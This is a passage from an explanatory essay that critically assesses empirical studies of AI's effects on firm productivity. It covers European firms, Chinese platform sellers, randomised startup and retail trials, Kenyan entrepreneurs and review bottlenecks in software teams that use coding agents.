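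To deal with selection, Aldasoro and colleagues matched each European firm with American firms in the same sector that had similar size, innovation, investment, management practices and outside finance. They used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI as an instrument for the European firm's own adoption. If 60 percent of the American firms resembling one Dutch manufacturer use AI, and 30 percent of those resembling another do, the first manufacturer has the higher predicted adoption.

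The researchers defend this choice in a column that a reader quotes in the comments on Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*. They argue that American firms face different laws, regulations and policies, so their adoption should reflect how useful the technology is to a certain kind of firm rather than anything peculiar to Europe. This answers some objections well. For example, a German subsidy that helped firms both buy AI and modernise their factories wouldn't affect adoption in Ohio.

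Using American adoption to estimate AI's effect on European firms doesn't deal with shocks that affect both regions. When the pandemic moved shopping online, web retailers in both regions had more reason to buy analytics software, and their sales per employee could have risen from the extra customers. American adoption would then predict European productivity even if the software had no effect. Aldasoro and colleagues control for country, sector and year, but those controls wouldn't remove the effect of a boom in online retail in one year unless the researchers also controlled for each sector in each year.

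*Mind the Gap*, a comparison of AI adoption in Europe and the United States, found that industries using more AI have recently had faster productivity growth, and that the difference is similar in both regions. AI could have caused this pattern, but so could booms in the same industries in both regions, and the paper doesn't test which explanation is right.

A more basic problem is that the instrument depends on firm characteristics that can affect productivity directly. European firms are matched to American counterparts on size, management, investment and finance, and differences in these characteristics are why two European firms in the same sector get different values of the instrument. Well-managed firms, for example, produce more per worker with or without AI, and well-managed American firms are probably also quicker to adopt it.

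It wouldn't take much to produce a false result. If a high value of the instrument makes a European firm 20 percentage points more likely to adopt, a direct productivity advantage of only 0.8 percent would be enough:

0.8 ÷ 0.20 = 4 percent

The researchers' controls for firms' finances reduce this risk. Close matching doesn't help with exclusion, even if the matched firms are "virtually identical" in the characteristics measured, as the column claims. A closer match makes American adoption a better predictor of European adoption, but it also means the two firms share more other influences. A useful check would be to test whether American adoption rates also predict how productive the same European firms were before they had any AI.

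The summary of *AI adoption, productivity and employment* attributes the gain to capital deepening (more capital per worker) because employment didn't fall. Stable employment does show that firms produced more instead of making the same output with fewer people, but they could have done so by using their existing capital more efficiently. With a weight on capital of 0.30, as in the American survey of finance executives, capital per worker would have to rise by about 13 percent to account for the whole gain, and a firm investing that much is probably making many changes besides adopting AI.

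The gains went mainly to medium and large firms. Adoption was also more common among larger firms, at 45 percent of those with over 250 employees compared with 24 percent of those with 10 to 49. Workers at adopting firms earned higher wages, which could mean that AI made them more productive or that better-paying firms hired more skilled people.

### Listed companies before and after ChatGPT

Not every study finds an immediate gain. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 that industrial AI at first lowered productivity and profits, especially at older businesses, with gains coming later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, after its shape on a chart. Firms pay for new equipment and reorganise production well before they see the benefits.

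Rice and Guerrini look for the same pattern in listed companies. They count a company as an adopter once a language model has found evidence in its earnings calls, two quarters in a row, that it is using or investing in AI. They pair 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same broad sector that never adopted. The table gives the change in adopters' yearly growth relative to their matches, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

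| Change in yearly growth, percentage points | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.8 (−3.1 to −0.4) | +0.7 (−0.9 to +2.4) |
| Employment | −0.3 (−1.2 to +0.5) | −0.7 (−1.3 to −0.1) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 (−2.7 to −0.2) | +1.6 (−0.1 to +3.3) |

Rice and Guerrini conclude that companies used to absorb the cost of AI without cutting jobs, but that AI began to replace labour after ChatGPT appeared. Their estimates support only part of this conclusion. Employment growth slowed by 0.3 points in the earlier period and 0.7 in the later one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement in revenue per employee is clearer, at 3 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 5 if the two periods are treated as independent.

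Generative AI may not be the reason for the improvement. Some of the later figures come from companies that adopted machine learning before ChatGPT and may have been past the bottom of the J-curve by then. Companies' uses of AI have also changed. In 2015, 80 percent of the calls that mentioned using AI were about AI in products for customers, but by the end of 2025 internal uses were common too. The two columns therefore partly compare companies that sold AI with companies that used it to do their own work.

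Over the whole period, revenue growth at adopters slowed by 1.1 percentage points. Excluding American technology companies reduces the slowdown to 0.7 points, which is no longer statistically significant. It also reduces the fall in employment growth from about 1 point to 0.8, which remains significant.

Measures of adoption based on what companies disclose can also give higher scores to firms that are good at describing themselves. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Larridin tested Larridin's own tracker of corporate AI use, along with other public signals, on 564 companies. Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* reports that six of the seven measures were associated with faster revenue growth. The association weakened for several of the broader measures, including measures of adoption, after the researchers accounted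 for industry, company size and earlier growth.

The most robust measure was how specifically a company described its AI in its annual filing. The most specific companies grew 8 percentage points faster than the least specific. But success could cause the detailed disclosure, because a company whose AI project has succeeded has figures to publish, while one whose project has failed may prefer to describe it in general terms. Larridin also has an interest in finding that measuring AI use carefully benefits companies. None of the measures predicted stock returns over the following four months or was associated with higher profit margins.

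### Small shops on a Chinese platform

The largest estimate comes from the study with the best record of who used generative AI and when. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that added generative AI to the software its sellers use to run their shops. From April 2024, the system could write product titles and make images and videos. From July, it also produced daily performance reports, compared a shop with its competitors, suggested products and suppliers, and helped with customer service. Sellers got one month free and then paid RMB 99 (about $14) a month.

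The researchers linked the platform's logs of each seller's AI requests to its monthly sales from October 2023 to July 2025. They matched adopters with similar sellers and compared how the two groups changed. Among sellers with annual sales below RMB 5 million (about $700,000), adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent and the number of orders by 47.0 percent. Almost all of the gain came from more orders, since the average order value grew by only about 3 percent (1.516 / 1.470 ≈ 1.03).

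One of two reasons Barwick and colleagues give for the growth is that AI made routine work cheaper. Adopters produced more material about their products and updated their listings more often while spending less staff time on each order. Gains were largest at shops whose costs had been highest relative to sales.

The other explanation is better information. A small shop knows little about what customers across the platform want, and customers know little about the shop. The AI draws on data from the whole platform, and adopters' listings contained more detail. Sales rose most in markets where demand was hard to predict and buyers had trouble finding the right product.

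### Were the shops about to grow anyway?

Suppose a lamp seller orders 40 new designs from a factory. Each one needs photographs, a title and a description, so she subscribes to the AI in the month the lamps arrive. Her sales then rise because she has more lamps to sell. The platform's records would show adoption followed by faster product updates, more customers and higher sales, just as they would if the AI had caused the growth. Matching her with a shop that had the same sales in the month before she subscribed wouldn't help, because those sales don't reflect the factory order.

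The low price removes one common confounder, since shops don't need to raise funding to pay $14 a month, but it also makes the size of the effect harder to believe. If a shop with monthly sales of RMB 10,000 gains 51.6 percent and keeps a tenth of the extra sales as profit, it earns RMB 516 more for a fee of RMB 99. At that margin, the subscription would pay for itself at any shop selling more than about RMB 1,900 a month. Shops above that level that didn't subscribe were giving up profit, unless they would have gained much less than the shops that did. If so, the 51.6 percent applies to the shops that chose to adopt and would be too high for the rest.

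*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports sales gains of 0 to 16.3 percent in randomised trials of generative AI in online retail. A shop would need to compound nearly three separate gains of the largest size to reach 51.6 percent. That isn't impossible, because the platform's system covers six business functions.

Barwick and colleagues report that instrumental-variable estimates confirm their results. These estimates answer the objection that shops adopted the tools when they were already planning to grow, if the instrument led some shops to adopt for reasons unrelated to those plans or to anything else that affects sales. Launch dates offer another check. The platform decided when each tool became available, so shops that subscribed as soon as they could had less freedom to time adoption around their own expansion. If those shops had similar gains, planned growth would be a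 less likely explanation.

A plan to expand doesn't obviously explain why gains were larger where buyers had more trouble finding products. The fall in staff time per order is weaker evidence against this explanation, because any growing shop can spread its fixed tasks over more orders.

The records also cover sales on only one platform. A seller with shops on several platforms might move its effort to the one with the AI tools, and its sales there would then rise more than its total sales did.

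### Taking sales from rivals or enlarging the market

Adopters' growth might have come at other shops' expense, even if AI caused all of it. Barwick and colleagues tested for this by looking at whole product categories. AI should help most in categories where buyers and sellers were poorly informed before it arrived. If it only moved customers between shops in a category, the category's total sales would stay the same. Instead, existing firms in those categories sold more, more new firms entered, and more new products appeared. The researchers conclude that AI enlarged markets rather than just redistributing sales.

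This is good evidence that adopters didn't take all their extra sales from competitors in the same category, but it doesn't show how much of the 51.6 percent was new business. Customers who bought more clothes might have spent less on toys, or stopped using another website or a local shop. Categories with poor information may also have been growing faster for other reasons, such as more new fashions to sell.

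In an earlier example, generative AI enlarged the market on a Chinese website where people commission artwork. A leak of image-generating technology suddenly made anime-style pictures much cheaper to produce than other kinds. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) compared anime with other styles and found that anime prices fell by 64 percent, while orders rose by 121 percent and revenue by 56 percent.

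Those three figures fit together almost exactly as log points, because −64 + 121 = 57. They can't all be ordinary percentages, because a 64 percent fall in prices and a 121 percent rise in orders would have cut revenue by 20 percent (0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80). Read as log points, they mean that prices fell by about 47 percent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 percent. Demand was therefore elastic in Bessen's sense, since in logs orders rose nearly twice as much as prices fell. Most of the new orders came from individuals who wanted inexpensive pictures, not from businesses.

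### How 4 percent and 51.6 percent can both be right

The European estimate is for output per worker, while the Chinese one is for sales. A shop whose sales rise by 51.6 percent has more parcels to pack and more customers to answer. If its staff work 46 percent more hours as a result, its sales per hour rise by only about 4 percent:

1.516 ÷ 1.46 = 1.04

Nobody has published that figure for hours, but the example shows that a very large gain in sales can come with a small gain in productivity. Productivity can also rise while sales stay flat. A European manufacturer with a full order book, for example, might use AI to make the same goods with less labour.

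The firms also differed in size and in how quickly they could win customers. Many of the Chinese shops were tiny, and a shop with 20 orders a month needs only ten more to grow by half. A European firm with 300 employees would need many new customers to grow that much. The shops sell on a platform where a better title or photograph can bring in buyers within days, whereas a machine-tool maker may take a year to win a contract.

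The technology also differed. Aldasoro and colleagues count any firm that uses data analytics or AI, even if only in one department, while the shops got a set of generative tools designed for their daily work. This difference may explain why larger firms gained most in Europe and the smallest shops gained most in China. A firm that builds or installs its own system has to pay for data, software and training, and a large firm can spread those costs over more sales. The platform's operator had already paid these costs, and a shop with five employees got the same tools for the same RMB 99 as a much bigger one.

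## What happens when AI help is given to firms at random?

Studies that compare firms that chose AI with firms that didn't can't fully rule out that the adopters were about to grow anyway. Random assignment deals with this problem because a firm's plans don't affect which group it lands in. Researchers have used it to test generative AI on startups in an accelerator, on an online retailer's customers and on small-business owners in Kenya. The startups and the retailer gained, in some cases a lot. But only the Kenyan trial randomised whether a business got an AI tool, and it found no detectable average effect on revenue or profit.

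### What a lottery removes and what it leaves

Venture funding could add about 5 points to AI's apparent effect on growth in Kharazian and colleagues' payment data. Assigning AI help by lottery removes most of that bias. Suppose a lottery splits 500 firms, a fifth of them venture-backed, into two equal groups. The backed share would typically differ between the groups by about 3.6 percentage points. If backed firms grow 20 points faster than the others, that difference would shift the result by only about 0.7 points, in a random direction. A lottery also tends to balance traits nobody recorded, such as a founder's ambition. Interest rates and hiring booms affect both groups at once, so their effects also cancel out on average.

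Chance matters far more when the outcome is revenue, because a few startups earn most of it. Suppose 499 of 500 startups earn $2,000 each and the last one earns $500,000. If they are randomly split into two equal groups, the group with the top earner will have about twice the revenue of the other, even if the treatment does nothing.

For an experiment with N participants in two equal groups, the size of this problem is roughly

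standard error ÷ average = (standard deviation ÷ average) × 2 ÷ √N

The standard deviation measures how widely firms differ, and the standard error measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. An estimated effect has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant. Quadrupling the number of firms only halves the standard error.

A lottery also can't make the firms in a trial typical, or show what happens after the trial ends.

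### Teaching startups where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports on 515 startups in an online accelerator that the business school INSEAD ran from September 2025. According to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, the median team had four people. Every startup received about $25,000 in credits and tools from companies such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, plus three hours of technical training a week.

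The two groups of firms differed only in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 control firms studied standard topics such as defining their ideal customer, while the 255 treated firms studied how other startups had reorganised their work around AI. One of those startups was FazeShift, which collects payments that customers owe. Clerks normally do this by moving data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift automated the whole sequence and left people to handle the exceptions.

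By the end, treated firms had found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, 44 percent more than the control group's 6.1. They completed 12 percent more tasks, nearly all of them internal work such as building products and financial models. They did no more selling or pitching than the control group, but they were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high.

None of this measures the effect of adopting AI, because both groups had it:

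measured effect = result with AI and the case studies − result with AI and ordinary workshops

Kim and colleagues conclude that AI improves firm performance, which follows if the extra revenue came from the extra uses of AI. But the case studies also included lessons that weren't about AI. The founder of Ranger, another example company, sold software testing as a manual service from the first day and automated it later. Selling early may be good advice with or without AI. The trial's public registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), also describes the treatment as encouragement to use AI, so some of the effect may come from motivation.

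Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* reports an estimate from the paper that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26 percent, and the same doubt applies to it. The researchers used the lottery as an instrumental variable, which in effect spreads the revenue gain over the 2.7 extra uses (1.26^2.7 is about 1.9). The estimate is right only if the workshops raised revenue solely by increasing the number of uses.

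### How solid is the revenue figure?

The main data are founders' own weekly reports, as thinkingaides points out in *The Mapping Problem*, a reader's notes on the full paper. The founders were competing for $100,000 in seed funding, so they had some reason to exaggerate, but this would create a false gap between the groups only if the treated founders exaggerated more than the control founders. Two reviewers independently checked the reported uses of AI for duplicates and invalid entries, but revenue is harder to check this way.

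thinkingaides also notes that 46.6 percent of treated firms had revenue, compared with 48.1 percent of control firms. Since that is less than half in both groups, the median startup earned nothing with or without the case studies. The revenue gain therefore came from startups that earned larger amounts, and it was largest at the 90th percentile and above. A tenth of each group is only about 26 startups.

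These shares are hard to reconcile with the result for customers. Treated firms were 11 percentage points more likely to have won paying customers, which implies roughly 72 percent compared with 61 percent, yet they were slightly less likely to have revenue. Some customers may have signed up but not yet paid, or founders may have interpreted the two questions differently.

The paper's abstract gives no confidence intervals. For customers, a simple comparison of groups this size gives an interval of about 3 to 19 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain. For revenue, the formula above gives a rough threshold: with 515 startups, a 90 percent gain is significant only if the standard deviation of revenue is less than about five times the average. Startup revenue can easily vary more than that. Researchers can cap the largest values to get a steadier estimate, but here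 that would also remove part of the gain.

Kim and colleagues drew the lottery separately within groups of startups that were on the same continent, had made similar progress and used AI to a similar extent. This balanced the number of startups that already had revenue, but not the amount. They also registered their main outcomes in advance: uses of AI, an index of progress, and survival six months after the programme. The paper appeared in March 2026, before the six-month survival check was due. They listed revenue as a secondary outcome. A study that measures many outcomes is likely to find some effects by chance, so secondary results deserve more caution.

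Treated founders also expected to need 39.5 percent less outside capital, or about $220,000 less per startup. This figure doesn't measure what they raised or spent, so it doesn't prove that AI lets firms grow without a proportional increase in inputs, as *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard) claims. Ranger's story was partly about putting off venture capital, so treated founders may have lowered their targets because the workshop recommended it. The finding that demand for labour didn't change is likewise based on the jobs founders planned to advertise, and ten weeks is too short to see whether they kept to those plans.

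### Adding AI to a retailer's sales process

The experiments in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* isolate the effect of adding AI, but within a single company. Between September 2023 and June 2024, a large cross-border shopping platform tested generative AI in seven parts of its business. It randomly assigned customers, or products for advertisements, to groups with and without the AI, and kept prices the same for both. The platform's detailed data cover five of the seven parts. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

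| Where the retailer added AI | What the comparison group got | Sales (95% interval) | Share who bought | Spending per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | A message that no help was available | +16.3% (5 to 28) | +21.7% | −4.5% |
| Search in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation of the query | +2.9% (0.1 to 5.7) | +1.2% | +1.5% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, often very short or missing | +2.1% (0.5 to 3.8) | +1.3% | +0.8% |
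| Marketing messages on phones | Standard human-written messages | +1.6% (−5 to 8) | +3.0% | −1.3% |
| Titles of Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (−12 to 3) | −2.3% | −2.3% |

When sales rose, it was mainly because more people bought something. None of the changes in spending per buyer is statistically significant. With the chatbot, 21.7 percent more customers bought something and each spent about 4.5 percent less, which together account for the 16 percent gain in sales (1.217 × 0.955 ≈ 1.16). Customers didn't return more of what they bought, and they returned less in the experiments with product descriptions and marketing messages.

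Much of the chatbot's large effect is due to its comparison group, which got no help. In follow-up tests, the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Customers who had the chatbot, with a human to take over when needed, spent 11.5 percent more than customers who had only human agents, although that difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. The gain from product descriptions also depended on the original description. In the English-language test, sales rose 6.5 percent for products whose original description had fewer than 50 words and didn't change significantly for the rest.

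An experiment with more than 13 million customers could not settle whether AI-written marketing messages raised sales, because purchases were so rare that the standard deviation of spending was about 60 times the average. Only about 40 percent of the treatment group got the messages, so the effect on those who did could be nearer 4 percent. The advertising titles may have failed because nobody had tuned the model for advertising, and it left out keywords that shoppers search for.

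The platform's own analysts supplied the results for the other two uses, neither of which measures sales. AI raised the success rate in contesting customers' payment disputes by 15 percent, and live translation raised customers' reported satisfaction by 5.2 percent. The analysts did not say whether these results were statistically significant.

The researchers estimate that four of the uses together add about $5 a year in sales per customer. This is probably generous. It leaves out the advertising experiment and assumes that a typical customer consults the chatbot every two months, although the experiment included only people who had asked for help. About half of the $5 comes from search, which the platform tested in three languages that its old translation had handled poorly. The $5 is sales before subtracting the cost of the goods or the AI. An April 2026 listing had the paper under the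 title *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, and the new title is more accurate. One of the five researchers worked for the platform during the project, and two consulted for it.

### Which businesses gain?

Koning worked on both the startup trial and the Kenyan one. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomised access to a business assistant that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The experiment lasted five months. According to Columbia Business School, the 640 participants ran businesses such as farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés.

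The average effect on revenue and profit was too small to distinguish from zero. However, entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained over 15 percent. If the two groups were equally large, the average effect would be about +2.5 percent.

The tendency of weak businesses to recover and strong ones to slip back can't explain the split, because the researchers compared weak businesses that had the assistant with weak businesses that didn't, and both groups would have recovered equally. The gain among strong businesses is less certain than the headline suggests. The earlier working paper said high performers "benefited by just over 15%", while the published version says only that they "may have" benefited.

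Both groups asked the assistant similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. Suppose two shopkeepers ask how to increase sales, and the assistant suggests to both longer opening hours, a new supplier and a discount. The one who knows her margins will see that the discount would lose money, while the other may try it first because it is the easiest. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the split itself, because the owners chose which advice to follow instead of being assigned it at random.

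The startup trial's gains were also at the top, but the firms at the 90th percentile of revenue at the end of the trial were not necessarily ahead at the start. thinkingaides reports that startups that had made more progress did not benefit more from the case studies overall, and that the gain in customers was larger among startups that had none when they joined. The case studies may have helped some unproven startups do very well, whereas the Kenyan assistant widened an existing gap. At the retailer, shoppers who had bought little before responded most to the AI, but they were customers, who didn't have to decide how to use it.

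### What could a firm like Larch learn from these trials?

Larch, the invented software company with 100 employees and $20 million in revenue, is unlike any of the businesses in the trials. If it already pays for AI, the startup results are a reason to spend time studying how other firms have reorganised. Ten managers meeting for an hour a week over eight weeks would use 80 hours, or about $8,000 at $100 an hour. A revenue gain of 0.1 percent, or $20,000, would cover that, so the time could be well spent even if the true effect is a small fraction of the one reported. Acting on what they learn would cost more, and Larch may find it harder than the startups did. A team of four can change how it works in an afternoon, and the founders in the trial were presumably keener than most managers because they had signed up for a programme about AI.

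If Larch hasn't bought AI, the startup trial can't show whether it should. The retailer's experience is more useful because it points to work that a firm does badly or leaves undone. Larch might gain from a chatbot if customers' questions now go unanswered at night, but it might gain much less if its staff already answer them well. The retailer's managers picked the seven uses because they looked promising, so one Larch picked at random would probably do worse.

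The Kenyan trial, by contrast, is relevant to firms considering buying an AI tool for general business advice. An owner whose profits are lower than those of similar firms has some reason to get a second opinion before acting on an AI's advice. Today's models are much better than GPT-4 and may give fewer bad suggestions, but a business still has to choose among the good ones.

Competitors can also shrink the gain. According to *Unique Strategies and Average Treatment Effects*, strategy research has concluded that valuable strategies are specific to one firm and set it apart from rivals. The 515 startups were spread across the world and mostly sold different things. But if Larch and all its direct competitors copied the same reorganisation, customers might get lower prices and Larch might get little extra revenue.

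Larch could run a lottery among its own customers, but it probably has too few of them. If their spending varied as much as shoppers' spending did in the retailer's search experiment, Larch would need about 1.6 million customers for a 3 percent rise in sales to be statistically significant. With 2,000 customers, it could detect only changes of more than 80 percent.

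## Why can workers speed up without the firm producing more?

Software companies that adopt AI coding agents get much more code, but only a little more finished software. People still have to decide what to build, then review, test and release the code, and AI has sped up those steps less than it has sped up coding. Output might catch up once firms reorganise, or the slower steps might limit it permanently.

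### The arithmetic of one faster step

Suppose Larch, the invented software company, needs 100 hours of work to ship a feature. Coding takes 30 of them, and design, meetings, review, testing and release take the other 70. If AI makes coding twice as fast, the 30 hours become 15 and the feature takes 85, a saving of 15 percent. In general,

new time ÷ old time = 1 − s + s/k

where *s* is coding's share of the time and *k* is how many times faster it becomes. Even if coding took no time at all, the feature would still need 70 hours.

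The saving shrinks if the extra code slows down another step. If review time rises from 10 hours to 15, the feature takes 90 hours and Larch saves only 10 percent.

A step with a fixed capacity is a tighter constraint. Suppose only two senior engineers at Larch may approve changes, and together they can approve at most 20 a week. Developers used to submit 18 a week and now submit 22. Larch ships two more changes a week than before, and the approval queue grows by two a week. Any further speed-up in coding only makes the queue grow faster. Imas expects restructuring, training and better tools to ease such bottlenecks fairly soon.

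### More code at 718 software firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed work from start to finish at 718 firms. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' work. The data cover about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes on GitHub, tasks in Jira (a program for tracking work) and calendar entries. Jellyfish also records the use of the generative AI tools GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

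The study used staggered adoption, comparing firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. It estimated separate effects for agents and for assistants, which only suggest code or answer questions.

| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (code submitted for review) | +5%, not significant | +23% |
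| Finished tasks and projects | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant; gains above 12% ruled out |
| Total employment | no significant change | no significant change; a fall above 2.9% ruled out |
| Engineers employed | no significant change | no significant change; a fall above 13.8% ruled out |

A Jira task counts as finished once its code is running in the live product. If teams with agents took on bigger tasks, a simple count of finished tasks would miss some of the gain. Chen and Stratton therefore used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

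These results are consistent with a useful gain, since 10 percent more software from the same staff would be valuable to a firm. But they rule out finished work growing as fast as code. We also can't tell from them whether the software that shipped was better. Jellyfish, discussing an earlier version of the study, suggested that engineers may spend the time they save testing or tidying old code, and that many firms use AI mainly for low-risk work such as minor bugs.

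The employment estimate is precise for total staff but not for engineers. It does not rule out a loss of 13 engineers at a firm that had 100.

### Why code gets stuck in review

After firms adopted agents, average review time rose by 49 percent and comments per pull request by 35 percent. The share of pull requests with changes requested rose from 13 to 25 percent, although the average pull request was no bigger. These figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August paper.

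Together these figures explain much of the flat output. Before agents, reviewers sent back 13 of every 100 pull requests and passed 87 without changes. With agents, developers submitted 123 pull requests for every 100 they had submitted before, and reviewers sent back about 31 and passed 92. Submissions rose by 23 percent, but the number that passed first time rose by only 6 percent. This calculation is rough because it treats averages across many firms as if they described one.

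Reviewers may be sending back more code because agents write worse drafts. They may also be applying stricter rules. One junior engineer told the researchers that, after AI-generated code had caused outages, the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all such code. Better models would help if the drafts are the problem, but if the rules are also responsible, managers would have to relax them.

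Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November revision of the study with data to August 2026. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, so reviewers may be catching most of the extra mistakes. In 82.8 percent of cases the reviewer already knew the code, which is a reason to doubt that a firm can clear the review queue quickly by hiring.

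Firms could also use AI to review code. Nearly 80 percent had AI review tools by March 2026, but the tools took part in only 10.8 percent of pull requests. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, however, 47 percent said their organisations relied on agents to review the code those agents had written, and 45 percent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review.

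The firms did move labour towards review, where the bottleneck was. In the revised study, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. At a company that starts with the equivalent of 38 people coding and 20 reviewing, coding would lose the equivalent of 8.6 people and review would gain 8.7. Developers' work would change a great deal while headcount stayed the same. Total hours similarly held steady at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

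### How far can more code raise output?

Individual developers on GitHub also show smaller gains in finished software than in code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits, worked on 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases. These gains are larger than those at Jellyfish's customers partly because a firm that has adopted agents still employs people who don't use them.

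Demirer and colleagues summarise the narrowing with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. With equal weights on the two inputs, and both set to 1 at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

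output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, but even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent, because human effort hasn't changed. Once code has doubled, 20 percent more human effort raises output by a further 17 percent, so a firm has good reason to move developers into review. The researchers' own model chains several such stages, and the equal weights here are only for illustration.

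Customers can be a bottleneck too. The number of new apps in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't risen in any of the three stores. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

### Do procurement delays make adoption dates random?

Chen and Stratton assume that early and late adopters would have followed similar paths without AI. They argue that security checks, legal approval and trial runs take longer at some firms than at others, for reasons plausibly unrelated to growth.

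*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides a way to test that argument. It studies Copilot adoption at 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Early adopters were larger and had been hiring more people before Copilot's business version launched in January 2023. Relative to other firms, adopters' technical headcount was already rising and their technical hiring was already slowing before they adopted Copilot. A regression based on adoption dates links Copilot to 1.8 percent more technical staff and 5.1 percent less technical hiring, but because of these earlier trends, neither figure is a reliable estimate of AI's effect.

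One kind of procurement delay looks close to random. Each firm had a scheduled review of its GitHub contract, on a date set before Copilot went on sale to businesses. Buying Copilot was easier during the review because the lawyers, security staff and budget holders were already meeting. In each of the months before the review, about 4 percent of the firms that had not yet adopted Copilot did so. This rate did not rise as the review approached, but jumped in the month of the review. Firms with early and late reviews were similar in most respects, though those with early reviews were larger.

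Raymond and Dillon therefore used the review date as an instrumental variable. A year later, firms that adopted because of a review were hiring about 39 technical people a quarter instead of 55, or 29 percent fewer, while their technical headcount showed no change.

Paperwork delays adoption for reasons unrelated to growth, but a firm's adoption date also depends on how it was growing. This weakens the case for treating adoption dates as random among Jellyfish's customers, although those firms may differ from the multinationals, and agents arrived later than Copilot. If selection explained the whole 1.8 percent headcount gap and biased the Jellyfish estimate by the same amount, the data would be consistent with a fall in employment of up to about 4.7 percent, instead of 2.9 percent. The Copilot study has no data on finished work, so it can't be used to correct that estimate in the same way.

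Unchanged headcount can also hide a large change in hiring. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter is 64 a year, or 0.8 percent of the average firm's roughly 8,000 employees. An estimate that rules out only falls of more than 2.9 percent couldn't detect a change that small. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. A firm might hire this way if it had plenty of code but too few people able to check it. However, Copilot was mostly an assistant in those years, and the evidence of a review bottleneck is for agents.

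### Why measured productivity can dip first

The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that the dip at the start of a J-curve can be partly a matter of accounting. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and redesign its products. This work is an investment, like building a factory, but the statistics mostly record the wages and leave out what the firm has built. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) describes the later part of the curve, when productivity growth speeds up as these investments mature.

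Larch has 100 employees and $12 million in value added, or $120,000 each. Suppose ten of them spend a year working out how to organise the company around coding agents. The other 90 produce $10.8 million, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent to $108,000. If the new procedures are worth the $1.2 million of output Larch gave up, its true output is still $12 million:

true output = measured output + value of the unrecorded investment

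The next year, all 100 return to ordinary work and produce $13.2 million, 10 percent more than they did originally. Measured productivity rises 22 percent that year, more than twice the real improvement since the start. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth in the first year and overstate it in the second.

Some evidence suggests that reorganisation matters. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. These are customers' impressions, reported by the company that sells Claude. The INSEAD startup trial also suggests that reorganisation matters, since startups that studied other firms' reorganisations found more uses for AI.

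### The dip in American factories

The fullest evidence of a J-curve is McElheran and colleagues' study of manufacturers, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. Its performance data end in 2022, so it mostly covers AI that predates generative AI. The researchers define AI as any machine-based system that learns about its surroundings and then makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, such as a camera system that learns to spot faulty parts.

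Plants' total factor productivity was at first 1.3 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in an index of AI use. The estimated loss grew to about 44 percent with an instrumental variable based on whether a lack of AI skills had held the plant back. McElheran and colleagues apply the larger figure only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having those skills, not to digitally advanced plants that would have adopted it anyway. The larger estimate is startling, and a small flaw in the instrument could account for much of it.

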